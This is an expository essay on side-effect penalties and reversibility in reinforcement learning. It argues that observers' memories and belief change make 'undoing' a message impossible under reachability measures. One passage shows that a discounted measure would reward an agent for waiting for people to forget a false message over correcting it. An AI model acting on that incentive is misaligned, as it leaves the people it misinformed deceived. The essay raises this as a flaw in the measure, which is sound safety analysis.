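# Why reachability-based reversibility breaks down when other people observe and react

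## What reversibility means in a gridworld, and what it takes for granted

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act in an environment and giving it a numerical reward based on the results. Researchers working on the safety of these agents call an action reversible if the agent can then return to the state it was in before. Classical planning, an older branch of artificial intelligence, has nearly the same definition. Under the version in *POLAR* (2026), an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state.

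The definition of reversibility now matters in practice because agents built on language models change files, databases, access rights and public information for their users. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that permission to use a tool does not determine whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it, and they label 536 such tools in a registry, using a five-level scale of reversibility. But much of the theory behind such labels was developed in simulated worlds a few cells wide with a single agent. The definition is easiest to examine there because all its parts are visible.

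### Cells, moves and vases

A gridworld is a board of cells, like a chessboard. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a suite of them in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, none larger than ten cells by ten. The agent occupies one cell and can move left, right, up or down, but stays put if a wall is in the way. It loses 1 point for every step and earns 50 points for reaching the goal cell. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 100 steps. The board then returns to its starting arrangement and the agent tries again.

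Formally, such a world is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, each a full description of the world at one moment as the model represents it (here, the cells that the agent and each movable thing occupy). It also has a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each possible next state after a given action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A discount, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the past makes no difference unless the present state contains a trace of it.

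The standard example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). A cleaning robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as a disruption of the environment that the agent did not need for its objective. Breaking the vase is a side effect because the robot could have gone around it, but breaking eggs to make an omelette is not, because the task requires it.

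A designer can always add a fine for broken vases, and then another for scratched furniture, and so on without end. Hence the search for one general rule. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write it as a subtraction. At each step the agent receives

r − β · d(s; b)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state that the action led to, and b is the baseline, the state that serves as the point of comparison. The function d measures how far s deviates from b, and β sets how heavily the deviation weighs against the task. With a sensible β the penalty outweighs the moment saved by walking through the vase, and the reward for the omelette still outweighs the penalty for the eggs. A flat prohibition cannot manage this. An agent that must never lose its way back to the starting state will never make an omelette, however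 much anyone pays for it.

There are three common choices of baseline:

- Starting state: the state of the world when the agent began.
- Inaction: the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- Stepwise inaction: the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action.

"Doing nothing" here means taking a special action, the noop, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. The baseline need not be a good state. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes, this literature uses it to measure the agent's impact, not to judge how well the agent performs. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes it did not cause, and it may even gain by interfering with other people to prevent those changes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through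 Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) prefers stepwise inaction because of that penalty.

### How surely and how soon the agent can get back

That leaves the measure d. An obvious candidate is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps a policy takes to get from x to y, E is the average over any randomness in the environment, and the maximum is over all policies. The discount γ is at most 1 and is separate from the discount for rewards.

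If γ is 0.99, a cell five steps away across open floor has reachability 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. If no policy ever reaches y, N is infinite and R is 0. If the only route crosses a bridge that holds half the time and otherwise drops the agent into a pit permanently, R is a little under one half. When γ is exactly 1, distance doesn't matter, and R is the highest probability of ever reaching y under any policy.

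Because R is a maximum, it describes what the agent could do if it tried to return and chose every move perfectly, whether or not it ever does return. The maximum is taken over the agent's moves only. Other people's actions are part of the transition probabilities, as the weather would be.

The unreachability penalty is 1 − R(s; b). It is 0 when the agent is at the baseline and 1 when there is no way back. With γ at 1, the penalty applies only to irreversible moves. With γ below 1, the agent also gets a small penalty for being steps away from a baseline it can still reach, about 0.05 in the five-step case.

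Researchers already used return to the start in safe exploration, the study of how an agent can learn about a world without getting stuck in it or wrecked by it. Most learning algorithms of the time assumed that the world is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe this as a world where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", and point out that a robot helicopter does not recover from a crash. They therefore allowed a policy only if, when the agent is recalled, a return policy can bring it back to its home state with at least a chosen probability, δ.

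Under Moldovan and Abbeel's definition, a trip can be unsafe even when a way back certainly exists. Suppose the agent considers two worlds equally likely, and the way back is through a different door in each. The trip counts as unsafe because the agent would not know which door to take. In a simulated drive over two square kilometres of Mars, the explorer with δ at 0.98 learned more than twice as much about the terrain as one with no safety rule, by their measure of uncertainty removed (7,680 against 3,214). The explorer with no safety rule had driven into a crater and stayed there.

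In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies together, one that attempts the task and one that restores the starting conditions. Before each move, the agent checks the reset policy's value estimate, which in the simplest case is the probability that a reset will succeed. If the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over instead. In a small grid, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of resets that had to be forced from outside by 78 percent without slowing learning. The intuition behind the method was that reversible sequences of actions are safe because the agent can always undo them. For a robot that pushes a puck around a table, "safe" and "undoable" mean nearly the same thing.

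### The box in the corner

The ability to return to the start fails as a general measure of side effects, even in a very small puzzle. Leike and colleagues modelled their Box environment on the warehouse game Sokoban. A box blocks the agent's way to the goal, and the agent can push it but not pull it. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent could still push it back.

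Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, reports scores of 45 points for the corner route and 43 for the detour. A hidden score, which the agent never sees, represents what the designer really wanted. It subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner, so the corner route drops to 35 and the detour scores higher at 43.

An unreachability penalty does not close the two-point gap. Suppose the agent takes the detour, walks round the box and pushes it back to where it was. The agent is now on the far side of the box and cannot return to the cell where it began. A state includes the positions of both the agent and the box, so the starting state is unreachable after either route. The penalty is 1 in both cases, and the agent may as well take the short route.

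Krakovna and colleagues checked this with tabular Q-learning, a simple method that stores a value estimate for each state-action pair. They tested every combination of baseline and measure and averaged the results over 20 runs. On a scale where the detour scores 1 and the corner scores 0, unreachability scored 0 with all three baselines.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, got the same result from the other direction, by giving the agent a bonus for being able to return. The bonus was enough to make the agent go around a vase in its path. But in Box, the agent caused one side effect per episode, the same number as an agent with no safety term. The bonus also changed nothing in two larger puzzles, where the task itself was irreversible because the agent had to collect coins that vanish on collection. They illustrate this with a cook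 who, once the recipe calls for an egg, earns the same bonus for breaking the egg as for setting the kitchen on fire. Krakovna calls this the "what the hell effect".

The repair was to stop asking about one state and ask about all of them. Relative reachability is

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where the sum runs over every state x and |S| is the number of states. For each state, take how reachable it would be from the baseline and subtract how reachable it is now. Ignore any gains, and average the losses.

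An appendix to the 2018 paper applies this to two vases that the agent can break but not mend. There are four states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With γ at 1, the agent can reach all four from the starting state. After breaking one vase, it can reach only the current state and the one with both broken. It has lost two of the four states, so the penalty is 1/2. If it breaks the other vase too, it can reach only one state, and the penalty rises to 3/4. The unreachability penalty would be 1 after the first vase and stay at 1 after the second.

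For any number of vases, the same sum comes to 1 − 1/2ᵏ after k breakages. The first breakage adds 1/2, while the tenth adds about 1/1,000. Relative reachability responds to the size of the damage, but each breakage adds half as much as the one before, a weakness that the small example hides.

In the Box gridworld, relative reachability is sensitive enough to distinguish pushing the box into a corner from pushing it to the right. A box in the corner cuts off every state in which the box is not in a corner, and a box pushed to the right cuts off fewer. The agent took the detour and scored close to 1 with every baseline, as it also did under attainable utility, a related measure based on possible rewards instead of states. Computing relative reachability exactly requires the reachability of every state from every other, which Krakovna and colleagues accept is not feasible much beyond gridworlds.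 The measure also counts all states equally, including those nobody cares about, and they suggest learning weights from human feedback.

Box is still used to test agents. Gallego gave it to agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with a description of the grid that didn't mention safety. The agents mostly pushed the box into the corner, whether or not they were prompted to reason step by step. Nothing in the description suggested that the box mattered, so it would be unfair to call this reckless. When the agents also got a one-bit warning after each dangerous move and could rewrite their own instructions between rounds, the typical run on either model ended with the detour. But the warnings came from the hidden score, so the moves that did lasting damage already had to be specified outside the agent.

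### Five things the grid takes for granted

Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the older criterion of returning to the start deals with side effects in environments where "the agent is the only source of change" and "the objective does ...". Otherwise, they wrote, "a more general criterion is needed". They proposed relative reachability, together with a better baseline, for environments that fail either condition. Their method still assumes other conditions of the gridworld, some stated in the papers and others unstated but true of every world in them.

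The agent is the main source of change. Other things move in some grids, such as objects on a conveyor belt, but they follow fixed rules. Leike and colleagues left multi-agent problems out of their suite because these proved harder to specify as gridworlds. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) say the literature on side effects also mostly concerns passive things, such as broken or unreachable objects. They add that a bystander can lose influence over what happens next while every state stays as accessible as before, in which case a reachability measure would not change.

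The agent sees the whole, true state at every step. Krakovna and colleagues also supplied a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover is a partial exception because it has to discover the height of the ground as it goes, but the ground does not change while it explores.

The state of a gridworld does not represent anyone's mind. One of Leike and colleagues' grids represents a warehouse corridor where people may need to switch the agent off so that it does not collide with the workers, but the workers are "not shown". Similarly, *Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, divides an agent's state into an epistemic part (the agent's own context, beliefs and information) and a world part (the changes its actions have caused outside). Neither definition mentions what anyone else believes.

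Reversibility in a gridworld assumes that states can recur. A state in a grid is a short list of positions, so if the same positions recur, the state is the same, whatever happened in between. Ergodicity is the strong form of this assumption, and ergodic Markov chains remain a common tool in the field, according to *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026). Moldovan and Abbeel dropped the strong form for physical systems because they break, but their criterion still requires a home state that the agent can enter twice. In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues offer a softer version that gives partial credit for reaching a similar state, but then someone has to define what counts as similar.

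Effects in these gridworlds show up quickly. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, and only 20 in one of the conveyor-belt grids. Plain stepwise inaction compares the world where the agent acted with the world where it did nothing, just one step after the action. It therefore misses the damage when the agent sets a vase on a moving belt and the vase breaks two steps later. The paper's fix is to run both worlds forward with the agent idle, which works if the model correctly predicts what will happen.

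### An order, a cancellation and a correction

Ordinary office work breaks all five conditions at once. For example, an agent that handles purchasing for a firm emails three suppliers that an order is cancelled, then sends a correction twenty minutes later saying the order stands. By then, supplier A still hasn't opened the first email, supplier B has read and forwarded it, and supplier C has resold the goods.

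A purely physical state, like the gridworld's, would consist of positions and settings: where the goods are, whether the order is open or closed in the firm's system, which messages are in which mailbox, and which are marked as read. How reversible the cancellation looks depends on how many of these the state includes.

If the state includes only the goods and the order status, the correction looks nearly perfect. At A and B, the goods are on the shelf and the order is open, just as before the first email, so the unreachability penalty is 0. Only C differs, because its goods now belong to another buyer. This state description does not distinguish supplier B, who read the cancellation and passed it on, from supplier A, who has not yet heard of it.

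Including the mailboxes gives the opposite result. Each supplier now has two new messages, which the agent cannot remove. The agent therefore cannot return to the earlier state in any of the three cases, and the penalty is always 1, whether an email went unopened or a consignment was lost. The box example has the same problem.

Relative reachability would do better, up to a point. It would give C a much higher penalty than the others, since the sale rules out every future in which C delivers those goods from its own stock. It might give B a slightly higher penalty than A, because a message was marked as read and somebody's mailbox holds an extra copy. Krakovna had already allowed, in general terms, that people might care about some effects even if those effects remove no future options. The effect here is that B and whoever received the forwarded copy believed the order was cancelled, and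 may still believe it, but the physical state doesn't include their beliefs.

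## Why no earlier state returns once observers remember

Under the gridworld definition, an action is reversible only if an earlier state can be reached again. Adding observers' beliefs to the state does not fix this definition, because memories accumulate and a state that includes them does not recur.

### The argument, premise by premise

The following argument is a derivation from the definition of reachability, not an experimental result.

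1. Observers are part of the world. An observer is any person or system that perceives the agent's actions, or their traces, and keeps a memory of them. Supplier B is one, and so is the server that delivered the email.
2. Observers remember. Once the agent has acted, some observer has a memory that it did not have before, and nothing that happens later removes it.
3. A full description of the world includes those memories, so the state after the action differs from every state before it.
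4. No policy can therefore lead back. The reachability of every earlier state is 0, the unreachability penalty is 1, and every observed action counts as irreversible.

The state has to include observers' memories to satisfy the Markov property. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009) accepts a summary of the past as a state only if the future is predictable from that summary and the next action. Suppose two worlds have the same goods on B's shelf and the same open order in B's system, but B remembers a cancellation in only one of them. B will behave differently in the two, for example by packing the goods in one and telephoning to ask in the other. They are therefore different states, even though every object is in the same place.

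Theorists of general reinforcement learning have long worked with states that never recur. They treat the agent's whole history, everything it has perceived and done, as its state. In the notation of *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a history of length n consists of n − 1 percept-action pairs plus a final percept. Every step makes the history longer, and two sequences of different lengths cannot be equal. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) therefore states that "no history ever repeats", which rules out any algorithm that learns by counting visits to a state. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), no summary simpler than the full history is sufficient in the general case.

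Those histories are the agent's own, but an observer who keeps a diary creates a similar record in the world, where the agent can't discard it.

A diary would also defeat methods that estimate reversibility from experience. In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) keep a score Φ for each action in each state. After the action, the agent has K steps to get back to exactly the state it left. A return counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and Φ is a moving average of these results. Each time the agent takes the action, it loses λ(1 − Φ) from its reward, where λ sets the size of the penalty. With a diarist in the world, the agent never gets back to an earlier state, so every score sinks towards 0 and the agent ends up losing the full λ whatever it does.

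The older method that Sorstkins and colleagues wanted to replace trains a classifier to predict which of two states usually comes first. If the states appear in either order, the step between them counts as reversible. If the state includes a diary, the classifier could order every pair correctly by comparing diary lengths, and it would rate every step irreversible.

### A door and a log

A door is easy to put back as it was. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. It ought to close the door behind it, because strangers may walk in. Under the stepwise inaction baseline it has no incentive to, because once the door is open, doing nothing leaves it open. Krakovna therefore leans towards the plain inaction baseline, in which the agent never opened the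 door.

A neighbour across the street now keeps a log of the door. The sums below apply the relative reachability formula from Krakovna and colleagues to this case, which is not in their paper. The sums set γ to 1 and leave out inaction rollouts, the refinement that runs both worlds forward with the agent idle.

Without the log there are two states, door open and door closed, and the agent can get from either to the other. Neither opening nor closing the door incurs a penalty.

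Suppose the neighbour writes a line only when the door moves. The log has room for n − 1 lines, and the episode ends when it is full. The door starts closed, so it is open when the number of lines is odd and closed when it is even. The n possible states form a chain from the blank log to the full one, and the agent can only move forward along it. Opening the door permanently cuts the agent off from one state, the closed door with a blank log. It can still reach all the others, so the penalty is 1/n. Closing the door cuts it off from the state it has just left, which adds another 1/n. The damage and the repair therefore receive equal penalties, 1/10 each in a ten-state chain.

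The inaction baseline still penalizes the repair. It compares the present with an untouched door and a blank log, so the penalty is 1/n while the door is open and 2/n once the agent has closed it. Closing the door could still be worth it if burglars were likely to come in and remove many more options, but the log only adds to the penalty for closing.

A security camera keeps a fuller log, with an entry for every time step, even when nothing happens. If an episode lasts three steps and the agent either does nothing or moves the door at each one, there are two possible recordings after one step, four after two and eight after three. With the blank recording at the start, that makes 15 states, which form a binary tree whose branches never rejoin. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a paper on testing agents with Atari games, describes an unbounded version of this tree, in which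 every state is a distinct history.

If the agent moves the door at step one, it can no longer reach the branch it would have entered by doing nothing. That branch contains seven states (1 + 2 + 4), so the penalty is 7/15. Moving the door at step two cuts off three states, for a penalty of 3/15, and moving it at step three cuts off one, for a penalty of 1/15.

| Log and baseline | Opening the door | Closing it at the next step | Leaving it open instead |
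|---|---|---|---|
| No log, either baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes only, stepwise inaction | 1/n | 1/n | 0 |
| Changes only, inaction | 1/n | 2/n | 1/n |
| Every step, stepwise inaction | 7/15 | 3/15 | 0 |
| Every step, inaction | 7/15 | 3/15 | 3/15 |

With the camera, every action other than doing nothing gets the same penalty at any given step. The formula counts the states that inaction would have kept within reach and ignores any gains, so the penalty depends only on the size of the inaction branch. Giving the agent more choices, such as smashing the door or burning the house down, would change the fractions, but the penalties at each step would still be equal. Inaction rollouts would also change the fractions, but the branches would still have no states in common.

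Krakovna and colleagues also tested a variant that penalizes gains as well as losses. In the tree, this adds the size of the branch the agent took to the penalty. An act that left little to do afterwards would then be penalized less than a mild one, which is the opposite of what a safety penalty should do.

The stepwise penalty for acting does depend on timing. In a long episode with two choices at each step, it is close to 1/2 at the first step and 1/4 at the second, and it keeps halving. The agent could therefore make the penalty for any act small by delaying it.

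If the baseline is the starting state, even doing nothing counts as irreversible. The camera has recorded one more step, so the agent can't return to the start, and the unreachability penalty is 1 whatever it does. Krakovna and colleagues found a physical version of this problem in a gridworld with a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt. A hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end, and the test is whether the agent interferes. The agent can't return both the dish and itself to their starting positions, so its penalty stayed at 1 and it left the sushi alone. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* compares this constant penalty to a penalty for movement, and acknowledges that the agent avoided interfering "arguably, for the wrong reason".

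### Observers who forget

The second premise, that nothing removes a memory, is too strong for many observers. Suppose the camera keeps only the last m steps and records over the rest. The agent opens the door, closes it, and then m steps pass in which nothing happens. The recording now shows only a closed door. If it also showed only a closed door at the start, the earlier state has returned.

With γ at 1, every state is then reachable from every other, and all the penalties in the table drop to 0. A discount below 1 gives intermediate penalties. If m is 100 and γ is 0.99, returning from the open door to the earlier state takes 101 steps, one to close the door and 100 to wait, so its reachability is 0.99¹⁰¹, or about 0.36. For a single camera pointed at a single door, this seems a fair measure of how far the agent has undone its action.

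This account fits the suppliers much less well, because they acted before they forgot. By next spring C may have forgotten why it sold the goods, but they will still belong to another buyer. B forwarded the email, so someone else now knows what it said. The earlier state can't return until everyone the message reached has forgotten it, so the wait is as long as the longest memory among them, and it never ends if even one of them keeps a permanent archive.

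The correction is also an event that each supplier who reads it would have to forget before the earlier state could return. If suppliers remember only the last m minutes and do nothing in the meantime, an agent that says nothing after the cancellation gets back to the earlier state twenty minutes sooner than one that sends the correction at minute twenty. With a discount below 1, waiting for people to forget a false message would therefore score higher on the measure than telling them it was false.

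### Observers that someone can reset

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) is a benchmark for robots that learn without anyone tidying up between attempts. To test whether a situation is recoverable, its program saves the complete state of the simulator, including its record of which objects are touching. The program then tries different ways of getting back and restores the saved state exactly, which leaves no trace of the attempt in the simulator.

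The benchmark's dataset labels each of its 44.9 million transitions with whether recovery was possible, and these labels remain outside the simulator after a reset. The simulator and the labels together have therefore not returned to their earlier state, even though the simulator has. A reset erases memories only from systems whose earlier state someone saved.

The rollback in *Learning to Undo* needs the same control over the environment. When an action turns out much worse than the agent estimated, the algorithm returns the agent to the state it has just left. In a small grid with a cliff along one edge, the full method cut falls by more than 99.8 percent, and tests with parts of the method removed suggested that the rollback mattered most. The rollback works there because the grid is a program whose state the algorithm can overwrite, and it contains no observers who would remember the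 fall.

Supplier B's ordering system is also a program, and B could restore it from a backup made before the first email. That would delete the cancellation and every order received since the backup. But the employee who read the email would still remember it, and so would the person it was forwarded to. A resettable observer is therefore an exception to the second premise, but it helps only if all the observers can be reset and someone has the authority to reset them. Neither condition is usually met when an agent emails other firms.

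### Almost every action is irreversible anyway

Researchers who study side effects already accept the argument's literal conclusion, that no earlier state returns. In *Reversible changes* (2019), Stuart Armstrong writes that "with a tiny set of exceptions, all our actions are irreversible". His example is a robot kicking a bucket of water into a pool, and he doesn't mention anyone's memory. Alex Turner, who developed the attainable utility measure, replied that his approach hardly depends on literal reversibility.

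These researchers already accept that the yes-or-no test gives the same answer every time when applied to a complete description of the real world, even for an empty building with no observers. The recurrence argument therefore does not refute anything they still defend, and its conclusion that actions have permanent consequences is not a new discovery.

Armstrong still considers many things reversible in practice, because people can return to a state so similar to the earlier one that they don't care about the difference. Deciding what is similar enough takes some knowledge of what they care about.

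Krakovna took much the same view in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). When the host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that nobody could return every molecule of air to its earlier position, she answered that the description of the state should be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences that matter to people. A description with only one state would be too coarse for somebody who prefers a green vase to a red one, because it could not distinguish between them.

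Even without observers, details such as the positions of molecules prevent an earlier state from returning exactly. The standard solution is to use a coarse description that leaves out details that don't matter. This works for molecules because nobody cares where a particular one is, and nobody's plans depend on it. But a supplier's memory of a cancellation also prevents the earlier state from returning, and it does matter, because the purchasing firm cares about it and the supplier acts on it.

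### Leaving minds out of the state

A modeller can still leave out minds, and for some purposes should. Shaik and Venkataraman treat a situation as recoverable if the robot can get back to any of the situations from which the task normally starts, not necessarily to one exact state. In one experiment, a robot arm moves objects about on a table. For arms that had learned without resets, the share of test runs that ended with an object permanently out of reach rose from 0.10 to 0.95 as the goals came closer to the edge. With a shelf just below the edge, within reach of the arm, the share was zero, although objects left the table just as often.

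A definition of reversibility should distinguish a fall onto the shelf from a fall onto the floor. If the state included a permanent recording from a camera above the table, the two falls would be equally irreversible. No one's beliefs matter to that experiment, so the coarse state, which leaves out the recording, is the right one.

Leaving minds out of the state is the wrong choice for the three suppliers. If the state excludes minds and mailboxes, sending an email doesn't change it. A cancellation, a correction, a threat and a birthday greeting all leave the goods where they were, so each gets a penalty of 0 at the moment of sending. When C sells the goods, the state does change, but nothing in the description connects the sale with an email sent twenty minutes earlier, so the description is no longer Markov. An agent that used it could learn that goods sometimes get sold but could not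 represent why.

There are intermediate options between keeping the full log and keeping no log. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* describes two standard ways of handling histories that never repeat: measuring how similar they are, or merging them into groups and treating each group as a state. Krakovna and colleagues use a similarity measure of this sort when they give partial credit of e^(−δ) for reaching a state at distance δ from the target.

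Their formula can be applied to the neighbour's log of changes, again with no discount. Each extra line in the log adds w to the distance from the starting state, and a door in the wrong position adds D. Once the door is open, the agent can leave it open, at distance w + D, or close it, at distance 2w. Closing the door therefore increases the distance exactly when w is larger than D, meaning that a line in the log matters more than the door. Setting w to 0 removes the neighbour from the state, and an infinite w restores the exact test. The right w probably differs between a neighbour's log and a supplier's order book.

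Merging is the other option, and it looks more promising for the suppliers. The modeller could record only what B now believes about the order, not how B came to believe it. B's belief could then switch between "stands" and "cancelled", so earlier states could recur and messages would still affect the state. This works only if B behaves the same after reading both emails as before reading either.

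## What a message does to beliefs, and why a retraction is not its inverse

A state that records only supplier B's present beliefs can recur only if a later message restores the beliefs B held before the cancellation. Logicians have modeled in detail how messages change knowledge and belief, and in their models true and false messages have different effects.

### Knowledge as a set of open possibilities

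The standard model represents what people know by the possibilities they cannot rule out. Suppose the agent's email to the three suppliers also includes, by mistake, the unit price that the purchasing firm pays supplier A, which is 40 euros. Before the email, supplier B thought the price might be 40, 45 or 50 euros. The model treats each of these prices as a possible world. B knows a statement if it is true in every world that B can't tell apart from the actual one, so B knew that the price was at least 40 euros but not that it was 40.

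*Positive Announcements* (van Ditmarsch, French and Hales, 2018) defines a model as a set of worlds, a relation for each agent that links the worlds the agent cannot distinguish, and a list of the facts that hold in each world. A public announcement deletes every world in which the announced statement is false. "Public" means that everyone hears the announcement and everyone knows that everyone heard it. The email announcing a price of 40 deletes the worlds where the price is 45 or 50, so B then knows the price.

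### Why a true disclosure is permanent

A further true announcement can delete more worlds but cannot restore any. The actual world always remains, since everything announced so far is true in it. B therefore still knows the price, whatever else the agent truthfully tells the suppliers.

The general result covers what logicians call positive formulas. These are statements built from plain facts, denials of plain facts, "and", "or" and "agent a knows that". If a positive formula is true now, it is still true after any public announcement. The proof builds up from the simplest statements:

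1. Announcing something does not alter the plain facts in the worlds that remain, so those facts and their denials keep their truth values.
2. If two statements both survive an announcement, so do their "and" and "or" combinations.
3. "B knows φ" means that φ holds in every world B can't distinguish from the actual one. The announcement removes some of those worlds and adds none, and φ survives in the rest, so B still knows φ.

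The third step would fail for "B does not know φ". That statement is true only if B considers possible a world in which φ is false, and the next announcement may delete that world. In the extreme case, the announcement makes itself false, as when someone tells B that "A's price is 40 and B doesn't know it". Kooi and Ditmarsch (2006), in *The Secret of My Success*, call such an announcement an unsuccessful update. They call a statement successful if announcing it always makes it common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. All positive formulas are successful. *True Lies* (2016) adds that the same statements are successful whether the logic requires announcements to be true or only requires the hearers to believe them.

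Unlike the memory argument in the previous section, this result does not depend on B keeping a record of the email. Even if B forgets the email, the date and the sender, and the modeller leaves all of them out of the state, B's earlier state of knowledge is not restored as long as B still knows the price. If the agent can only make true announcements, the reachability of that earlier state is 0.

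The result assumes that the fact is fixed and that B doesn't forget it. "The price in March was 40" is fixed, since it stays true even if A raises its prices in April, whereas "the order stands" can be true at noon and false at one o'clock. The model also assumes that B reasons perfectly. No real supplier does, but reading a price off a page takes very little reasoning.

A second email asking the suppliers to disregard the figure would not delete or restore any worlds. Nor could it correct the figure, because the disclosed price contained no mistake. An email saying the figure was wrong might make B doubt it, but it would be a lie. It would replace B's true belief with a false one, and B held neither before the first email.

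It would also be hard to check whether such an undoing had worked. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that knowledge is easy to verify, for instance by watching the message arrive, but verifying that someone does not know something requires assuming that there are no private channels. That assumption would be false here, because B forwarded the email.

### Emails are not public announcements

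When a message reaches only some people, as most do, it also changes what people know about one another's knowledge. Van Benthem, van Eijck and Kooi (2006) extended the logic to analyse successive emails with "cc" and "bcc" lines. Suppose the agent sent the cancellation visibly addressed to all three suppliers but sent the correction separately to each. B and C have now both read that the order stands. B knows that C was sent the cancellation but doesn't know whether C has heard that the order stands. The correction has therefore restored the suppliers' belief about the order without restoring their beliefs about what the other suppliers believe.

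The sender's own knowledge has a gap as well. Su, Sattar and colleagues (2014), in *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge*, take the case where Alice sends Bob a message and Bob acknowledges it. In their model, Alice knows that Bob received the message only if the acknowledgement arrives, and Bob never knows whether it did. An agent that gets no reply to its correction is in Alice's position before the acknowledgement. (People can also learn things from an agent that sends no message at all, simply by seeing what it did.)

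### When the message was false

The order was never off, so the cancellation was a mistake, and the preservation result does not protect B's belief in it. The model that works so well for true announcements fails here. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) illustrates the problem with Alice, who believes that she locked her office door. Bob tells her it was open. The only world she considered possible was one with the door closed, so Bob's statement removes it and leaves her with none. Since a belief is whatever holds in every remaining possibility, she now believes every statement, including both that the door was open and that it was closed.

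The usual remedy is to rank the worlds by plausibility instead of deleting them. People believe whatever is true in the worlds they rank highest. A message they trust moves the worlds that agree with it above those that don't, keeping the old order within each group. People can then acquire false beliefs and later drop them, and the model can process the cancellation and the correction in sequence.

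The order may or may not stand, and the buyer's finances may be sound or in trouble. Suppose B ranks these four combinations as in the left-hand column.

| Rank | Before either email | After the cancellation | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stands, sound | cancelled, in trouble | stands, sound |
| 2 | cancelled, in trouble | cancelled, sound | stands, in trouble |
| 3 | stands, in trouble | stands, sound | cancelled, in trouble |
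| 4 | cancelled, sound | stands, in trouble | cancelled, sound |

The top row is the same before and after, so B again believes that the order stands and that the buyer is sound. Anyone who asked B what it believed would conclude that the correction had fully worked. But the second and third places have swapped. Suppose B now learns from a reliable source that the buyer is in trouble. Before the two emails, B would have moved to the best-ranked world with a buyer in trouble, in which the order is cancelled, and held the goods back. After them, the best-ranked such world is one in which the order stands, so B would pack the goods.

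This happens because each email makes B re-sort the worlds by whether they are "stands" or "cancelled" worlds, which overwrites B's earlier ranking between the two groups. If B had originally ranked both "stands" worlds above both "cancelled" worlds, the correction would have restored the whole ranking. So a false message can be fully reversible in this model, but that depends on details of B's ranking that the sender cannot see.

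### Giving up a belief and keeping its consequence

B may also draw conclusions in the twenty minutes between the emails. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) set out the standard theory of belief change, called AGM after their initials, in *On the Logic of Theory Change*. It treats a person's beliefs as a set of statements that includes all its own logical consequences. Expansion adds a statement and whatever follows from it. Contraction removes a statement while keeping as much of the rest as the postulates require. Revision adds a statement that conflicts with existing beliefs, after removing enough of them to keep the set consistent.

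Suppose B has no settled view yet on whether the order will go ahead, but believes that if the buyer cancels, the buyer is in trouble. That belief rules out one of the four combinations, a cancelled order from a sound buyer, and leaves the other three open. When B reads in the first email that the order is cancelled, only one combination is left, and B concludes that the buyer is in trouble.

Now B gives up "cancelled", which means readmitting at least one possibility in which the order stands. There are two, one with the buyer in trouble and one with the buyer sound. B can readmit either or both, so there are three ways to carry out the contraction.

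| B readmits the possibility that the order stands and the buyer is | B's beliefs after giving up "cancelled" | What B believes about the buyer after also accepting "the order stands" |
|---|---|---|
| in trouble | the buyer is in trouble | in trouble |
| sound | the buyer is in trouble exactly if the order is cancelled | sound |
| either | if the order is cancelled, the buyer is in trouble | no settled view |

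Only the bottom row returns B to its original beliefs. In the top row, B drops the premise but keeps the conclusion, even after being told explicitly that the order stands. The middle row is odder, since B ends up confident that the buyer is financially sound although no one has mentioned the buyer's finances. All three rows satisfy the AGM postulates. Which one B follows depends on what B finds plausible, for example whether solvent firms often send cancellations by mistake.

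One of those postulates, recovery, requires that if a person gives up a statement and then adds it again, all the original beliefs come back. In symbols, everything in K is also in (K ÷ φ) + φ, where K is the set of beliefs, φ is the statement, ÷ is contraction and + is expansion. This can look like a guarantee that changes of belief are reversible. All three rows of the table satisfy recovery. If B hears "cancelled" a second time, B again rules out whichever possibility B had readmitted, and goes back to believing that the order is cancelled and the buyer is in trouble.

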